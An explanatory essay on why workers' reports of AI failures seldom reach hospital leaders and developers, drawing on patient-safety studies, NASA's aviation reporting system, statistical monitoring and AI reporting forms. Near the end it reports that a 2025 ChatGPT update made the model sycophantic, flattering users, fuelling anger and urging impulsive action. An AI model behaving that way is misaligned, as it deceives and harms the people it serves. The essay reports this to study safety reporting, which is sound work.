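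A nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, along with extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients had clean beds, but the other unit now had less linen, and the people who supplied it did not learn that they had sent too little. When a call-centre worker retypes a phone number that the AI assistant has split in two, or a doctor adds a missing symptom to an AI-written note, the customer or patient likewise gets what they need, but the AI makes the same mistake next time.

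One exception shows that second-order problem solving can be as simple as a phone call. An inexperienced intensive care nurse moved a two-year-old to the cancer ward and left the sleeping child on a specialised bed that had to go back. The cancer nurse returned the bed, then called the intensive care unit's manager to explain what had happened, beginning with "I don't want to get anyone in trouble".

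The nurses were diligent and cared about their work. Nine out of ten of those the researchers watched for a whole shift stayed on afterwards without pay, for 45 minutes on average. Nurses lost about 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift to failures the hospital could have prevented, and reporting the causes would have taken more time away from patients. Many were proud of coping. Seventy per cent of the nurses interviewed thought their manager expected them to sort out daily disruptions themselves. One said her manager would respond to a small problem with "Solve it yourself." Asking for help could also make nurses look incompetent.

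The study is more than 20 years old, and a third of the observation took place at one small hospital. The other eight had good reputations for nursing, so ordinary hospitals might have done worse. The study's 93% figure covers missing supplies and equipment, not AI. But many AI failures are small, frequent and quick to correct, like the problems the nurses fixed without telling anyone.

In *Organizational Silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) use the title term for a situation in which most people in an organisation keep their concerns to themselves. They argue that silence often begins with managers who fear negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and give staff few ways to report bad news. Employees compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking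 up is useless or dangerous. The paper doesn't measure how common this is, but its argument suggests why a new reporting form may change little if managers still respond badly to what staff write on it.

The agency developers who dismissed staff doubts as fear of replacement held at least one of these beliefs, since they assumed that objections reflected the employee more than the tool. A caseworker who got that response once might not report the next problem.

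It matters whether staff stay silent from fear or because they think reporting is useless. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) argues that the inspector general's findings point mainly to the second reason. Its author, Mark Graban, is a consultant who sells a book on the subject. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because hospitals supplied the reasons for the missing records, and few would volunteer that their staff were afraid to report.

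Finnish health and social care workers gave their own reasons in a 2024 survey. In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, Koskiniemi, Syyrilä and colleagues (2025) analysed comments from 52 people who had reported incidents. They counted 19 comments about reports that led to no real change, 12 about a lack of feedback, and seven about blame or fear of the consequences. This partly supports Graban's view, but people too frightened ever to file a report would not be among the 52, and the survey didn't ask directly how managers handled reports.

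Some of the fear of reporting had a clear cause. One worker who used to file many reports said a manager had asked what was wrong with the worker, since so many incidents seemed to happen to the same person. In an earlier survey that Koskiniemi and colleagues cite, more than 60% of staff at a university hospital said that reporting an incident could lead to disciplinary action. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* also lists a culture of blame among its ten main patient safety concerns for 2026.

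The opposite of this fear is *psychological safety*, the shared belief that people can admit a mistake or raise a concern without ridicule or punishment. It could matter more for reporting AI failures than for reporting missing linen, because a worker who reports an AI failure may have to admit they missed it at first.

Psychological safety does not help much if staff see no reason to report. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 AI-related events in the FDA database, of which only 4% were near misses that users had recognised and stopped. In other studies, workers often caught AI errors. The FDA requires a report of a malfunction only if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury, so most of the errors workers catch don't have to be reported.

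### Passing it on

A report may reach someone who has no power over the system. In the 2012 study, staff entered 11 of the 40 reported events in a department's own records, such as a log of infections or skin wounds. The people responsible for safety across the hospital mostly learned of these events later, from summaries. One nurse's report of a pressure ulcer reached them at the end of the month.

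Separate reporting channels make it harder to see a pattern in AI failures. If one nurse reports a bad sepsis alert to the IT department, another tells the ward manager and a third files a safety report, each recipient has a single complaint and no reason to suspect the model.

Finnish managers who handled reports described more practical obstacles. The software sometimes sent a report to the wrong unit, and the right manager couldn't see it until the first recipient forwarded it. Staff changes did not always show up in the system. Some managers couldn't send a report to senior management in another part of the organisation, even when they knew the incident had happened there. Outside service providers did not use the software, so managers had to contact them some other way. A hospital with a similar system would have the same difficulty reaching an AI vendor.

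Organizations can fail to pass reports on even when the law requires it. In *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), HHS OIG found that hospitals should have reported 15 of the 94 captured events to a state or under the rules of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. They had reported five. Two of the other ten contributed to patients' deaths. In one of these, a patient with dying intestinal tissue had waited five days for surgery.

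The best available figure for this step is a third, though it comes from only 15 events. Hospitals often seem to have misunderstood the reporting rules. Staff at one hospital did not report an infection because they thought the patient had arrived with it, but HHS OIG's reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. When HHS OIG asked about some other events, staff couldn't tell whether anyone had reported them. Most AI failures aren't covered by any such rule, so a manager who doesn't pass one on isn't breaking the law.

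Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt and the subpostmasters' calls about Horizon show that the person who receives a report can also stop it from going further.

### Acting on it

Even when a report reaches the right person, it does not always lead to change. HHS OIG had enough information on 48 of the captured events to see what the hospital did next. Hospitals investigated 17 of them, and 11 led to a change. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events but changed a policy after only five.

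Some of this inaction is reasonable. HHS OIG's reviewers judged that better care could have prevented 43% of the harm events among the patients discharged in 2018, so hospitals may not have needed to change anything in response to many of the others. Hospitals said they did not investigate some events because they thought the event was unavoidable or a known risk of the treatment, or because they had already found and fixed the cause.

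In the 2012 study, hospitals did not investigate 12 of the reported events because they suspected these were isolated incidents. But staff had reported only 14% of all the harm events in the study, so the lack of other reports gave hospitals little reason to think an event was isolated. A leader who gets a single complaint about an AI system can easily make the same mistake.

When hospitals do act, they may correct the worker and leave the system as it was. Lean Blog recounts how a laboratory lost three tissue specimens in one day. After a first analysis, the hospital concluded that the technologist needed retraining. The laboratory's director later found that the lab was understaffed, was working to an artificial deadline and had no standard way to tell others when it was short-handed. After a failure in an AI-written note, a hospital could likewise tell clinicians to check their notes more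 carefully, while the tool went on making the same errors. The hospital can give that instruction the same day, but it needs the vendor's help to change the model.

If the 45 reports in the invented example were handled like HHS OIG's 48 events, about ten would lead to a change. The workers who sent the other 35 might never hear what happened. Finnish staff complained that the reporting software sent an automatic thank-you message, which did not tell them whether anyone had read the report. A nurse quoted by Tucker and Edmondson said that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying."

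If no one acts on reports at the last step, staff can therefore become less likely to report failures the following month. If the share of AI failures that staff report falls from 30% to 20%, leaders receive 30 reports instead of 45, even though the system has not improved.

### What a fall in reports means

In the 2012 study, administrators at ten of the 34 hospitals interviewed said that their reporting data could be hard to interpret. More reports of some kind of event might mean that it was happening more often, or that staff were reporting it more. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous, because

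reports = failures × reporting rate

where the *reporting rate* is the share of all failures that end up as reports to leaders. It was 4.5% in the invented example. Leaders know the number of reports but neither of the other two quantities. If reports drop from 45 to 30, any of the following could be true:

| Possible explanation | Failures | Reporting rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system improved | 667 | 4.5% | 30 |
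| Staff reported less | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| The system got worse and staff reported much less | 1,500 | 2% | 30 |

An executive who has just paid for an update to the system will probably prefer the first explanation.

The best-known evidence that reports can mislead in this way is Edmondson's (1996) *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. She studied medication errors in eight units at two hospitals and expected the best-led teams to make the fewest, but they had higher rates of detected errors. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, then observed the units and found that staff in some of them discussed mistakes openly while staff in others feared punishment. The open units tended to have the higher rates. Edmondson concluded that their nurses were probably more willing to report errors rather than more likely to make them.

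Eight units is a small sample, and she could not count errors that nobody detected. Some of the well-led units may really have made more mistakes, perhaps because their patients were sicker. But the result is a good reason not to rank wards by their number of reports. Suppose one ward has 50 AI failures and reports 40% of them, while another has 100 and reports 10%. Leaders see 20 reports from the first and 10 from the second, so the ward with more failures looks twice as good. If a leader then asks the first ward's manager to explain the high number, both wards will soon report fewer failures.

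To separate the two quantities, someone has to check a random sample of cases, including those nobody complained about. Suppose the invented system produces 20,000 outputs a month, and reviewers check 2,000 of them. If they find 100 failures in the first month, the failure rate is about 5%, or about 1,000 failures in all. If they find 150 in the second month, the total has risen to about 1,500. Leaders who received 45 reports in the first month and 30 in the second would then know that the third explanation was right.

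The sample has to be fairly large. If the reviewers checked 400 outputs a month, they would expect to find 20 failures and then 30, a difference that could well be chance. To tell which outputs were wrong, they also need a recording of the consultation for an AI-written note, and the patient's later outcome for a sepsis alert.

HHS OIG's work shows this is possible. For *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, its 2022 report on how often care harms patients, reviewers examined the records of the 770 patients whose cases OIG later traced. They found 299 harm events without relying on reports. A hospital could review an AI system's outputs in the same way, then check how many of the failures staff had reported. It would learn its reporting rate, which none of the hospitals in ECRI's survey could have worked out from reports alone.

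## What must a reporting channel do to give a reliable safety signal?

A hospital that checks a sample of its AI system's outputs can work out how many failures its staff leave unreported, but it learns nothing about the same system at other hospitals. US airlines had a similar problem in 1974. On 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling TWA's.

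The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, then agreed to pay for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA, the US space agency, has run it since April 1976. NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists the system's four principles: reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, and the operator is independent. NASA got the job because it does not enforce aviation rules or investigate accidents.

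### How NASA handles a report

NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends a report online or by post.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. The staff includes experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
3. If the report describes a hazard, the analysts can send an alert, without names, to an organisation with the authority to fix it.
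4. They combine reports of the same event, pick some for fuller analysis and may phone the reporter with questions.
5. They return the part of the form that has the reporter's name on it, as proof of submission, and delete the identifying details.
6. They add the fully analysed reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

Most reports stop before the last step. According to the FAA, fewer than 20% enter the database.

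One report can be enough for an alert. In 2023, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert led the FAA to find that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern. NASA could not have ordered either correction and depends on other organisations to act.

ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports by April 2026 and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. These figures show that people will use such a channel, but they don't measure how many accidents it has prevented, which NASA calls unknowable. *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not check whether reports are true. NASA uses alerts to ask recipients to look into possible hazards.

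People who report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) get limited immunity in return. The FAA may still find that they broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent, they have had no other in the past five years, and they reported it to NASA within ten days of the event or of learning about it. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a lack of competence. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities. According to a NASA presentation, ASRS has never revealed a reporter's identity.

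A nurse who followed a wrong AI suggestion but caught the mistake in time would be in much the same position as a protected pilot. If the patient were harmed, the closest equivalent in aviation would be an accident, which the immunity does not cover. A hospital would also find it harder to promise immunity. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but a hospital that promises not to discipline a nurse cannot promise that a licensing board or a court won't penalize the nurse.

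### Outside channels for hospital staff

ECRI has run a similar channel for medical devices, the Problem Reporting Network, since 1972. In August 2026 it added a route for suspected AI errors, whether or not they reached a patient. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate every report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a risk, they issue a hazard report to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

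That personal reply is an advantage over ASRS. Once NASA has deleted a reporter's name, it cannot write back to explain what happened, so it shares lessons with everyone through a monthly newsletter. Lack of feedback was one of the Finnish health workers' complaints about reporting. But ECRI cannot offer the kind of immunity the FAA gives pilots.

Reports can also go through the hospital. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which CHAI (2025) announced on 17 September. Under this guidance, hospitals should record AI failures and near misses in their existing incident systems, then send the details, without names, to an independent organisation that can look for patterns across hospitals. This could be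 a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that receives confidential reports. If the AI is a regulated medical device, the hospital should also use the FDA's reporting routes.

The guidance calls this "voluntary, blinded reporting" and argues that new regulation could stifle innovation. Voluntary reporting may produce very few reports, since hospitals in HHS OIG's study failed to file most of the reports the rules required. Hospitals might be more willing to file confidential reports that carry no penalty, but nobody has tested this for AI.

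Pilots also write to NASA directly, whereas under the hospital guidance a worker's report reaches the outside organisation only if the hospital passes it on. A manager who wants to protect a new AI system could therefore block the report. ECRI's network avoids this problem because clinicians can report to it themselves.

The Joint Commission followed up in June 2026 with a voluntary certification for organisations that use AI responsibly. It does not certify AI products. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists the certification's five areas. None explicitly includes incident reporting, although one covers monitoring safety performance.

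### What the hospital needs inside

An outside organisation can warn a hospital about an AI tool but cannot switch the tool off. In their March 2026 Duke-Margolis paper, Joyce and colleagues describe what a hospital needs for its own staff to investigate and act on a report. They drew on a workshop and on discussions with health systems, AI companies and regulators.

In the last section's example, an AI-written note left out a patient's drug allergy. The doctor who reports the allergic reaction may not know that AI wrote the note. The hospital should therefore keep a searchable inventory of its AI tools, with each tool's purpose, intended users and the person accountable for it, so that whoever receives the report can look up which tools the ward uses. An AI flag like Duke Health's belongs in the ordinary incident form, so that staff don't have to learn a second system.

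At Duke Health, the flag adds people who understand the tool to the usual safety review. An AI clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team work with the tool's clinical owner and its model owner, the two people accountable for it. The reviewer records the failure's cause, its severity and what might have happened if nobody had caught it. Duke keeps other complaints about AI, such as poor usability or unfairness, in a separate central record.

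Joyce and colleagues also suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for outputs that look wrong or strange. Clinicians could press it without deciding whether the problem is a safety event. In the allergy case, an earlier doctor might have used it after noticing a missing medicine in another patient's note.

Before introducing a tool, a hospital should decide what level of errors would make it pause the tool, who would make that decision and how staff would work without the tool. If nobody has planned how to go back to writing notes by hand, a leader may keep a faulty note-taking tool running because switching it off would disrupt the clinic. Hospitals that used Epic's first sepsis model faced a similar difficulty when they wanted to replace the model.

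The people who introduce a tool have a reason to defend it, so Joyce and colleagues want a separate governance team to oversee them, with no members in common if possible. This is weaker than NASA's independence from the FAA because both teams work for the same hospital. For example, another internal team might not have helped Colleen Taylor if her department's leaders wanted the savings from Robodebt. A 2026 commentary from the US National Academy of Medicine (NAM) found that all the countries whose strategies it reviewed had an independent national patient-safety agency, but that none had consistently put fair treatment of staff into practice.

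The Duke-Margolis paper describes good practice but does not measure the results of that practice. One of its three authors, Nicoleta Economou, helps run Duke Health's AI governance, so the paper's account of Duke's system comes from an insider.

### When reports add up

A hospital could follow all of this advice and still treat each report as a separate problem. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use reports as evidence about the AI system itself. In aggregated individual reporting, people report their own experiences with a particular AI system, someone analyses the reports together as they arrive, and certain results lead to action.

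Dai and colleagues contrast two US databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from the complaints as a whole, even though academics have found patterns in them. Officials monitor the other database, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), for side effects that appear unusually often. After the COVID-19 vaccines came out, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the added risk was mainly in younger men.

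Which organisation collects the reports affects how they can be used. A developer can change its model but may ignore or hide bad results. A hospital cannot change a vendor's model, but it can complain to the vendor and restrict how staff use the model. An outside body can put pressure on both, but it often has little information beyond the reports and may run out of money. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has lasted partly because the Federal Aviation Administration pays for it.

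An outside body can also combine reports from many hospitals, which makes a large difference when failures are rare. Suppose that ten hospitals of equal size use the same AI tool 5,000 times a day between them. One use in 2,000 fails, and staff report 5% of the failures. The number of reports a day is

5,000 × 1/2,000 × 0.05 = 0.125

or one every eight days on average.

| | One hospital | Ten hospitals together |
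|---|---|---|
| Uses a day | 500 | 5,000 |
| Failures a day | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Reports a day | 0.0125 | 0.125 |
| Average wait for the first report | 80 days | 8 days |

Pooling reports from the ten hospitals doesn't change how many reports staff send, but it lets every hospital learn from a report at any one of them. On average, staff report one failure in 20. If each hospital waits for its own first report, the ten will have had about 200 failures between them, compared with about 20 if they share the first one. United's near miss could have warned TWA in the same way.

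The 5% is invented, since nobody knows the true reporting rate for AI failures. If staff reported 20% of failures, the average waits would fall to 20 days and 2 days.

### How many reports are too many?

The ten hospitals would receive about 0.9 reports a week. Suppose, for simplicity, that one a week is normal, and that reports arrive independently of each other. Under the standard formula for rare events, the Poisson distribution, the chance of exactly k reports in a week is e⁻¹/k!, so the chance of five or more is

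1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.4%

Five reports in one week would therefore be a good reason to investigate. But someone who checks every week for a year has about a 17% chance of getting at least one false alarm. A hospital group that monitored 100 such tools would get about 19 false alarms a year, and its staff might start to ignore the alarms.

*Sequential tests* deal with this by allowing for repeated checks. One kind uses *e-values*, which *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains in an appendix. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. Each week, the analyst calculates a new e-value and multiplies the running product by it. If nothing has changed, the product has at most a one in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the analyst keeps checking.

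To test whether reports have doubled from one a week to two, the analyst can use 2ᵏ/e as the e-value for a week with k reports. Here is an invented month:

| Week | Reports | E-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.9 | 37.5 |

The total passes 20 in the fourth week, although no single week had five reports. A week with no reports would have cut the total by almost two-thirds. If reports really have doubled, a leader who waits for a week with five or more waits about 19 weeks on average, and the sequential test takes about half as long.

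Neither method removes the ambiguity in a count of reports, since a training session on the new AI flag could double the count without any increase in errors. Both methods also require a baseline, which nobody has when a tool is new. Reports are often not independent. If three nurses report the same wrong alert, the analyst should count one event, as NASA does when it combines reports.

### Finding the patients a tool fails

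Reports can also help identify groups that a tool fails unusually often, such as patients on dialysis. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to look for such groups using only the reports and the make-up of the population that uses the system.

Suppose that dialysis patients account for 10% of a sepsis tool's alerts but 20% of the reports about wrong alerts. They appear in the reports twice as often as expected. Either the tool fails them more often or staff are more likely to report its failures when the patient is on dialysis. In general,

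relative failure rate = over-representation in reports ÷ relative reporting

where relative reporting compares the number of reports per failure in this group with the average for all patients. If the hospital is confident that this is no more than 1.25, the failure rate for dialysis patients is at least 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 times the average.

The hospital cannot get the 1.25 from the reports, so it would have to estimate that number by checking a random sample of alerts from each group. It also has to know what share of all alerts each group receives, which an outside body could learn only from hospitals' or vendors' usage figures.

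Dai and colleagues turned this comparison into a sequential test that can monitor many groups at once and adjusts for the greater risk of a false alarm. On real vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, it found groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed this. These results are encouraging, but confirming a known problem is easier than finding a new one. The test would also miss a tool that failed equally often for everyone, because no group would stand out.

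### Noise, gaming and workload

Some reports will be wrong, because a clinician may blame the AI for a colleague's mistake or dislike an output that was correct. A steady flow of mistaken reports becomes part of the normal level, so it does not necessarily cause false alarms, but it can hide a real change. Suppose that genuine reports rise from one a week to two while staff also send three mistaken ones every week. The total rises from four to five, and a sequential test would take about three times as long to detect the increase as it would without the mistaken reports. Expert triage helps by removing mistaken reports before anyone counts them.

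People may also try to manipulate the numbers. The 2026 paper by Dai and colleagues compares this to "review bombing", in which crowds leave hostile online reviews to damage a product. Staff who want to get rid of a tool could flood the channel with complaints, and a manager who wants to keep it could discourage them from reporting. In a confidential channel, unlike an anonymous one, the operator knows who sent each report, so it can limit flooding by counting each person's complaints about an event only once. Discouragement is harder to deal with because unsent reports leave no record. A random check of the tool's outputs would expose both kinds of manipulation.

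Reporting also takes time. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 30.3% of healthcare professionals said long, complicated forms discouraged them from reporting, and 31.3% said a lack of feedback did. According to the review *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, staff at an English mental health trust called time the biggest barrier and resented entering information that other systems already held. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* also found that heavy workloads were a barrier to reporting.

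Duke's flag and the thumbs-down button make reporting less work, but someone still has to handle each report. A 2009 post on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog estimated that 30 million incident reports a year would take US hospitals 40 million hours and cost $2.4 billion, or 80 minutes and $80 per report. If staff pressed thumbs-down on 0.5% of the 5,000 daily uses in the example, the ten hospitals would get 25 complaints a day, which would take 33 hours to handle at 80 minutes each.

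The hospitals would have to reserve full investigations for serious cases and for patterns. The blog post quotes Kaveh Shojania, who argued that a reporting system should record many common incidents and the harm they caused, without investigating each one. A thumbs-down is quick to record but gives little information by itself. It becomes far more useful if the software automatically saves the output, input and model version, so that an investigator can later see what the clinician objected to.

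### Counting reports or investigating them

Even a channel with accurate reports and little paperwork may not make anyone safer. Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, criticised healthcare for concentrating on forms, categories and analytical tools. In the words of the paper's summary, "we collect too much and do too little". Macrae considered these tools an important foundation, but thought organisations learn from incidents mainly by investigating them, discussing them and changing how people work. A hospital could do every calculation in this section and still not know why its AI-written notes leave out allergies.

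*Opportunities for incident reporting* is a response by researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 reports from primary care in England and Wales. It agrees that collecting more reports should not be the aim, but argues that hospitals can still learn from the written descriptions in them. ASRS supports both sides. Its analysts read the reports and can issue an alert after just one, without waiting for a statistical test, but they can also search a database for similar events.

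Whether one report of an AI failure is enough to justify an investigation depends on the type of failure. If a note-taking tool leaves out an allergy that the patient clearly mentioned, one report and the recording prove the omission, and an investigator can run the recording through the tool again. Ten more reports would add little to the case for investigating. One report of a false sepsis alert or a wrong child-welfare score proves little about the tool, so the hospital or agency needs to count such errors.

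Investigators can also use counts to decide where to start, which partly answers Macrae. If most reports about a note-taking tool involve one clinic, investigators can listen to that clinic's recordings and may find that its rooms are noisy. To benefit, the hospital must pay for that work as well as the reporting software.

### Names on the record

The details needed to investigate an AI failure well can expose the person who reported it. To rerun the failure, an investigator needs the input, the output, the model version and often the time. In a hospital, the time and the patient's record usually reveal who was using the tool. A developer can use these details to find a fault, but a manager could also use them to prove that a nurse accepted a wrong suggestion.

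Li and Zhao (2026) discuss this conflict in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, as part of a broader proposal for recording the exceptions that written rules leave out. They warn that workers may hide or soften their accounts of failures if the records are permanent and carry their names. An organisation might then see fewer new kinds of failure and conclude that it has found them all. Li and Zhao call this "silence-induced false stability".

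A standard calculation shows how misleading the silence can be. Suppose that 300 uses in a row bring no failure report. If staff report every failure, a leader can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of uses fail, because

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If staff report only 5% of failures, a leader could see no reports even with a failure rate of up to about 20%. The leader can't tell from an empty list whether failures are rare or mostly unreported.

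NASA puts candour ahead of later follow-up. It asks its questions early, then deletes the name and destroys the original report, so it can't go back to the reporter if a similar event happens a year later. A hospital could handle AI failures in the same order by saving the technical record, letting an investigator speak to the worker, and then removing the worker's name from the version that others can read. Colleagues on a small ward might still guess who reported the failure.

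Li and Zhao suggest that organisations consider keeping learning records separate from disciplinary records, and decide who may read the original accounts. They do not want to abolish accountability, and they have not tested these arrangements. The FAA's rules draw one possible boundary by protecting pilots who report honest mistakes but not those who deliberately break rules. Joyce and colleagues want US policymakers to consider *safe harbours*, legal protections for hospitals that share information about AI failures. These would reduce hospitals' fear of lawsuits, but a nurse might still worry about how the ward manager would react to a report.

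### What has been tried on AI

Most of these features come from aviation or general patient safety. Some hospitals and other organisations now use them for AI, but that doesn't show that they work.

| Feature | Where it comes from | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, confidential operator | ASRS; ECRI's work on medical devices | ECRI has taken AI reports under its new route since August 2026, but has not shown that it finds failures sooner |
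| Immunity for the reporter | FAA rules for pilots | None; safe harbours for hospitals are only a proposal |
| AI flag and expert review | Ordinary hospital incident reporting | Duke Health uses both, without a published comparison |
| Inventory of AI tools | Hospital AI governance | Many health systems keep one; its effect on reporting is untested |
| Feedback from users | Software and consumer products | Researchers have analysed clinicians' comments on an AI note-taking tool |
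| Pooling across organisations | ASRS and VAERS | A US radiology registry pools outcome data from some AI tools |
| Sequential test for affected groups | Statistics; vaccine monitoring | Tested on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, not on workers' reports about AI |
| Plan to pause a tool | Hospital risk management | Recommended, but untested as part of a reporting channel |

The American College of Radiology's registry suggests a way around low reporting rates. Participating organisations send it outcome data automatically, and each receives feedback on how its own AI tools are performing. The registry can detect a fall in performance even if no radiologist complains. It is less likely to explain the fall, and it needs measurable outcomes, which a hospital may lack for AI-written notes.

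Researchers have come closest to testing workers' reports about AI in studying note-taking tools. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied feedback that clinicians at a large US health system had submitted about an AI scribe. The comments pointed to several risks to patients from transcription errors, most significantly in medication and treatment. The researchers could not tell how serious the overall risk was, and more study is needed to put the complaints in context. The analysis also did not correct for differences in how clinicians gave feedback. Because the researchers grouped comments that had already been collected, the study does not show how quickly those comments would have raised an alarm as they came in.

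## Do reports from the workplace reach AI developers, and do they act on them?

When a vendor builds an AI note-taking tool on another company's language model, a hospital that has gathered its clinicians' complaints still needs that company to change the model, and may have no contract with it. In the invented example of 1,000 failures a month, 45 reports reached the hospital's leaders. If the hospital passes half of those to the vendor, and the vendor passes half of what it receives to the model's developer, about 11 reach the developer. The developer then has to work out whether its model, the vendor's software or the hospital's settings caused each failure.

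There seem to be no published figures on how often workplace reports reach AI developers or how often developers act on them. The evidence comes from interviews with buyers, a comparison of reporting forms, and accounts that developers published after something went wrong.

### Road scores that a vendor would not explain

One US city bought an AI tool that scored the condition of its roads. A city council member noticed that the scores favoured investment in some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. When the city asked for an explanation, the vendor replied, "We cannot share that information with you because it's proprietary," according to the official who told the story to Kawakami and colleagues.

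The scores may have been right, since roads in wealthy areas could have been in worse condition, perhaps because they carried more traffic. The tool may also have had better data on those roads. The city could have checked the scores without the vendor by sending engineers to inspect a random sample of roads in rich and poor neighbourhoods. But if the inspections had contradicted the scores, the city still would not have known why and could not have corrected the tool.

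The official concluded that cities need to word their contracts carefully. But staff at the agency said it was hard to know what to ask for before a tool exists, and a vendor that dislikes strict terms can sell elsewhere. Some companies had told the official "point blank that it is not profitable to be ethical". Staff also feared that a city could become so dependent on a vendor that it no longer understood how its own services worked.

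An official at one agency suggested making vendors partly or fully liable for lawsuits over their tools, and letting agencies share ratings of vendors. The official also wanted federal requirements, because vendors couldn't avoid them by selling to less demanding customers. The study did not test these suggestions. For failure reports, the most useful contract terms would probably require vendors to name the underlying model, announce updates and answer reports by a deadline. One city's contract, by contrast, allowed only five support calls.

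### Twelve ways to report a problem

A worker or deployer could try to bypass the vendor and write to the developer. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, examined 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run some of them, while cybersecurity organisations and public databases run others. The researchers also collected comments from 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They found five recurring problems:

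| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| People can't find the right channel or learn how it works | Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports |
| Each system accepts and classifies different things | Google defines four kinds of attack through prompts, but its vulnerability programme accepts only three |
| Forms request too much or too little | One form has 53 fields and another has seven |
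| Recipients seldom share reports | There is little evidence that developers tell competitors whose models might have the same flaw |
| People get little advice about material that is illegal to possess | Few systems explain what to do if an AI model produces images of child sexual abuse |

Even a developer that wants to fix a fault may not get the details it needs. Developers told the researchers that people use the same model through many products. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, is available on a website, through a direct connection for programmers, and inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. The developer needs to know which model and version the person used, how they reached it and where they were. Most of the 12 reporting systems request only the model's name or leave the rest to a general comments box. A nurse whose hospital bought a note-taking tool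 may not know which model it contains.

These details also help a developer notice a fault. Suppose a developer normally receives 1,000 complaints a day, and a new fault adds 50. An increase of 5% is easy to mistake for normal daily variation. But if all 50 come from users of one version that normally gets 50 complaints a day, complaints about that version have doubled. The developer can see this only if the reports include the version.

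FLARE-AI, the researchers' own form, begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the problem has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but someone with more time can fill in up to 30.

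The software then turns the answers into a report in a standard format that computers can read. The reporter can download it or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, including flaws that have not hurt anybody, so a clinician could use it to report a near miss.

The form would solve only part of a frontline worker's problem. The 49 experts came from AI companies, universities, security organisations and similar bodies, and none represented a hospital, a call centre or a benefits office. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found. They knew far more about the systems than a nurse would, and they did not need a patient's record to explain the failure. The form does not oblige anyone to reply, and Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether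 it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### The ChatGPT update that felt "slightly off"

Even when a warning reaches a developer, the developer may have stronger-looking evidence that nothing is wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

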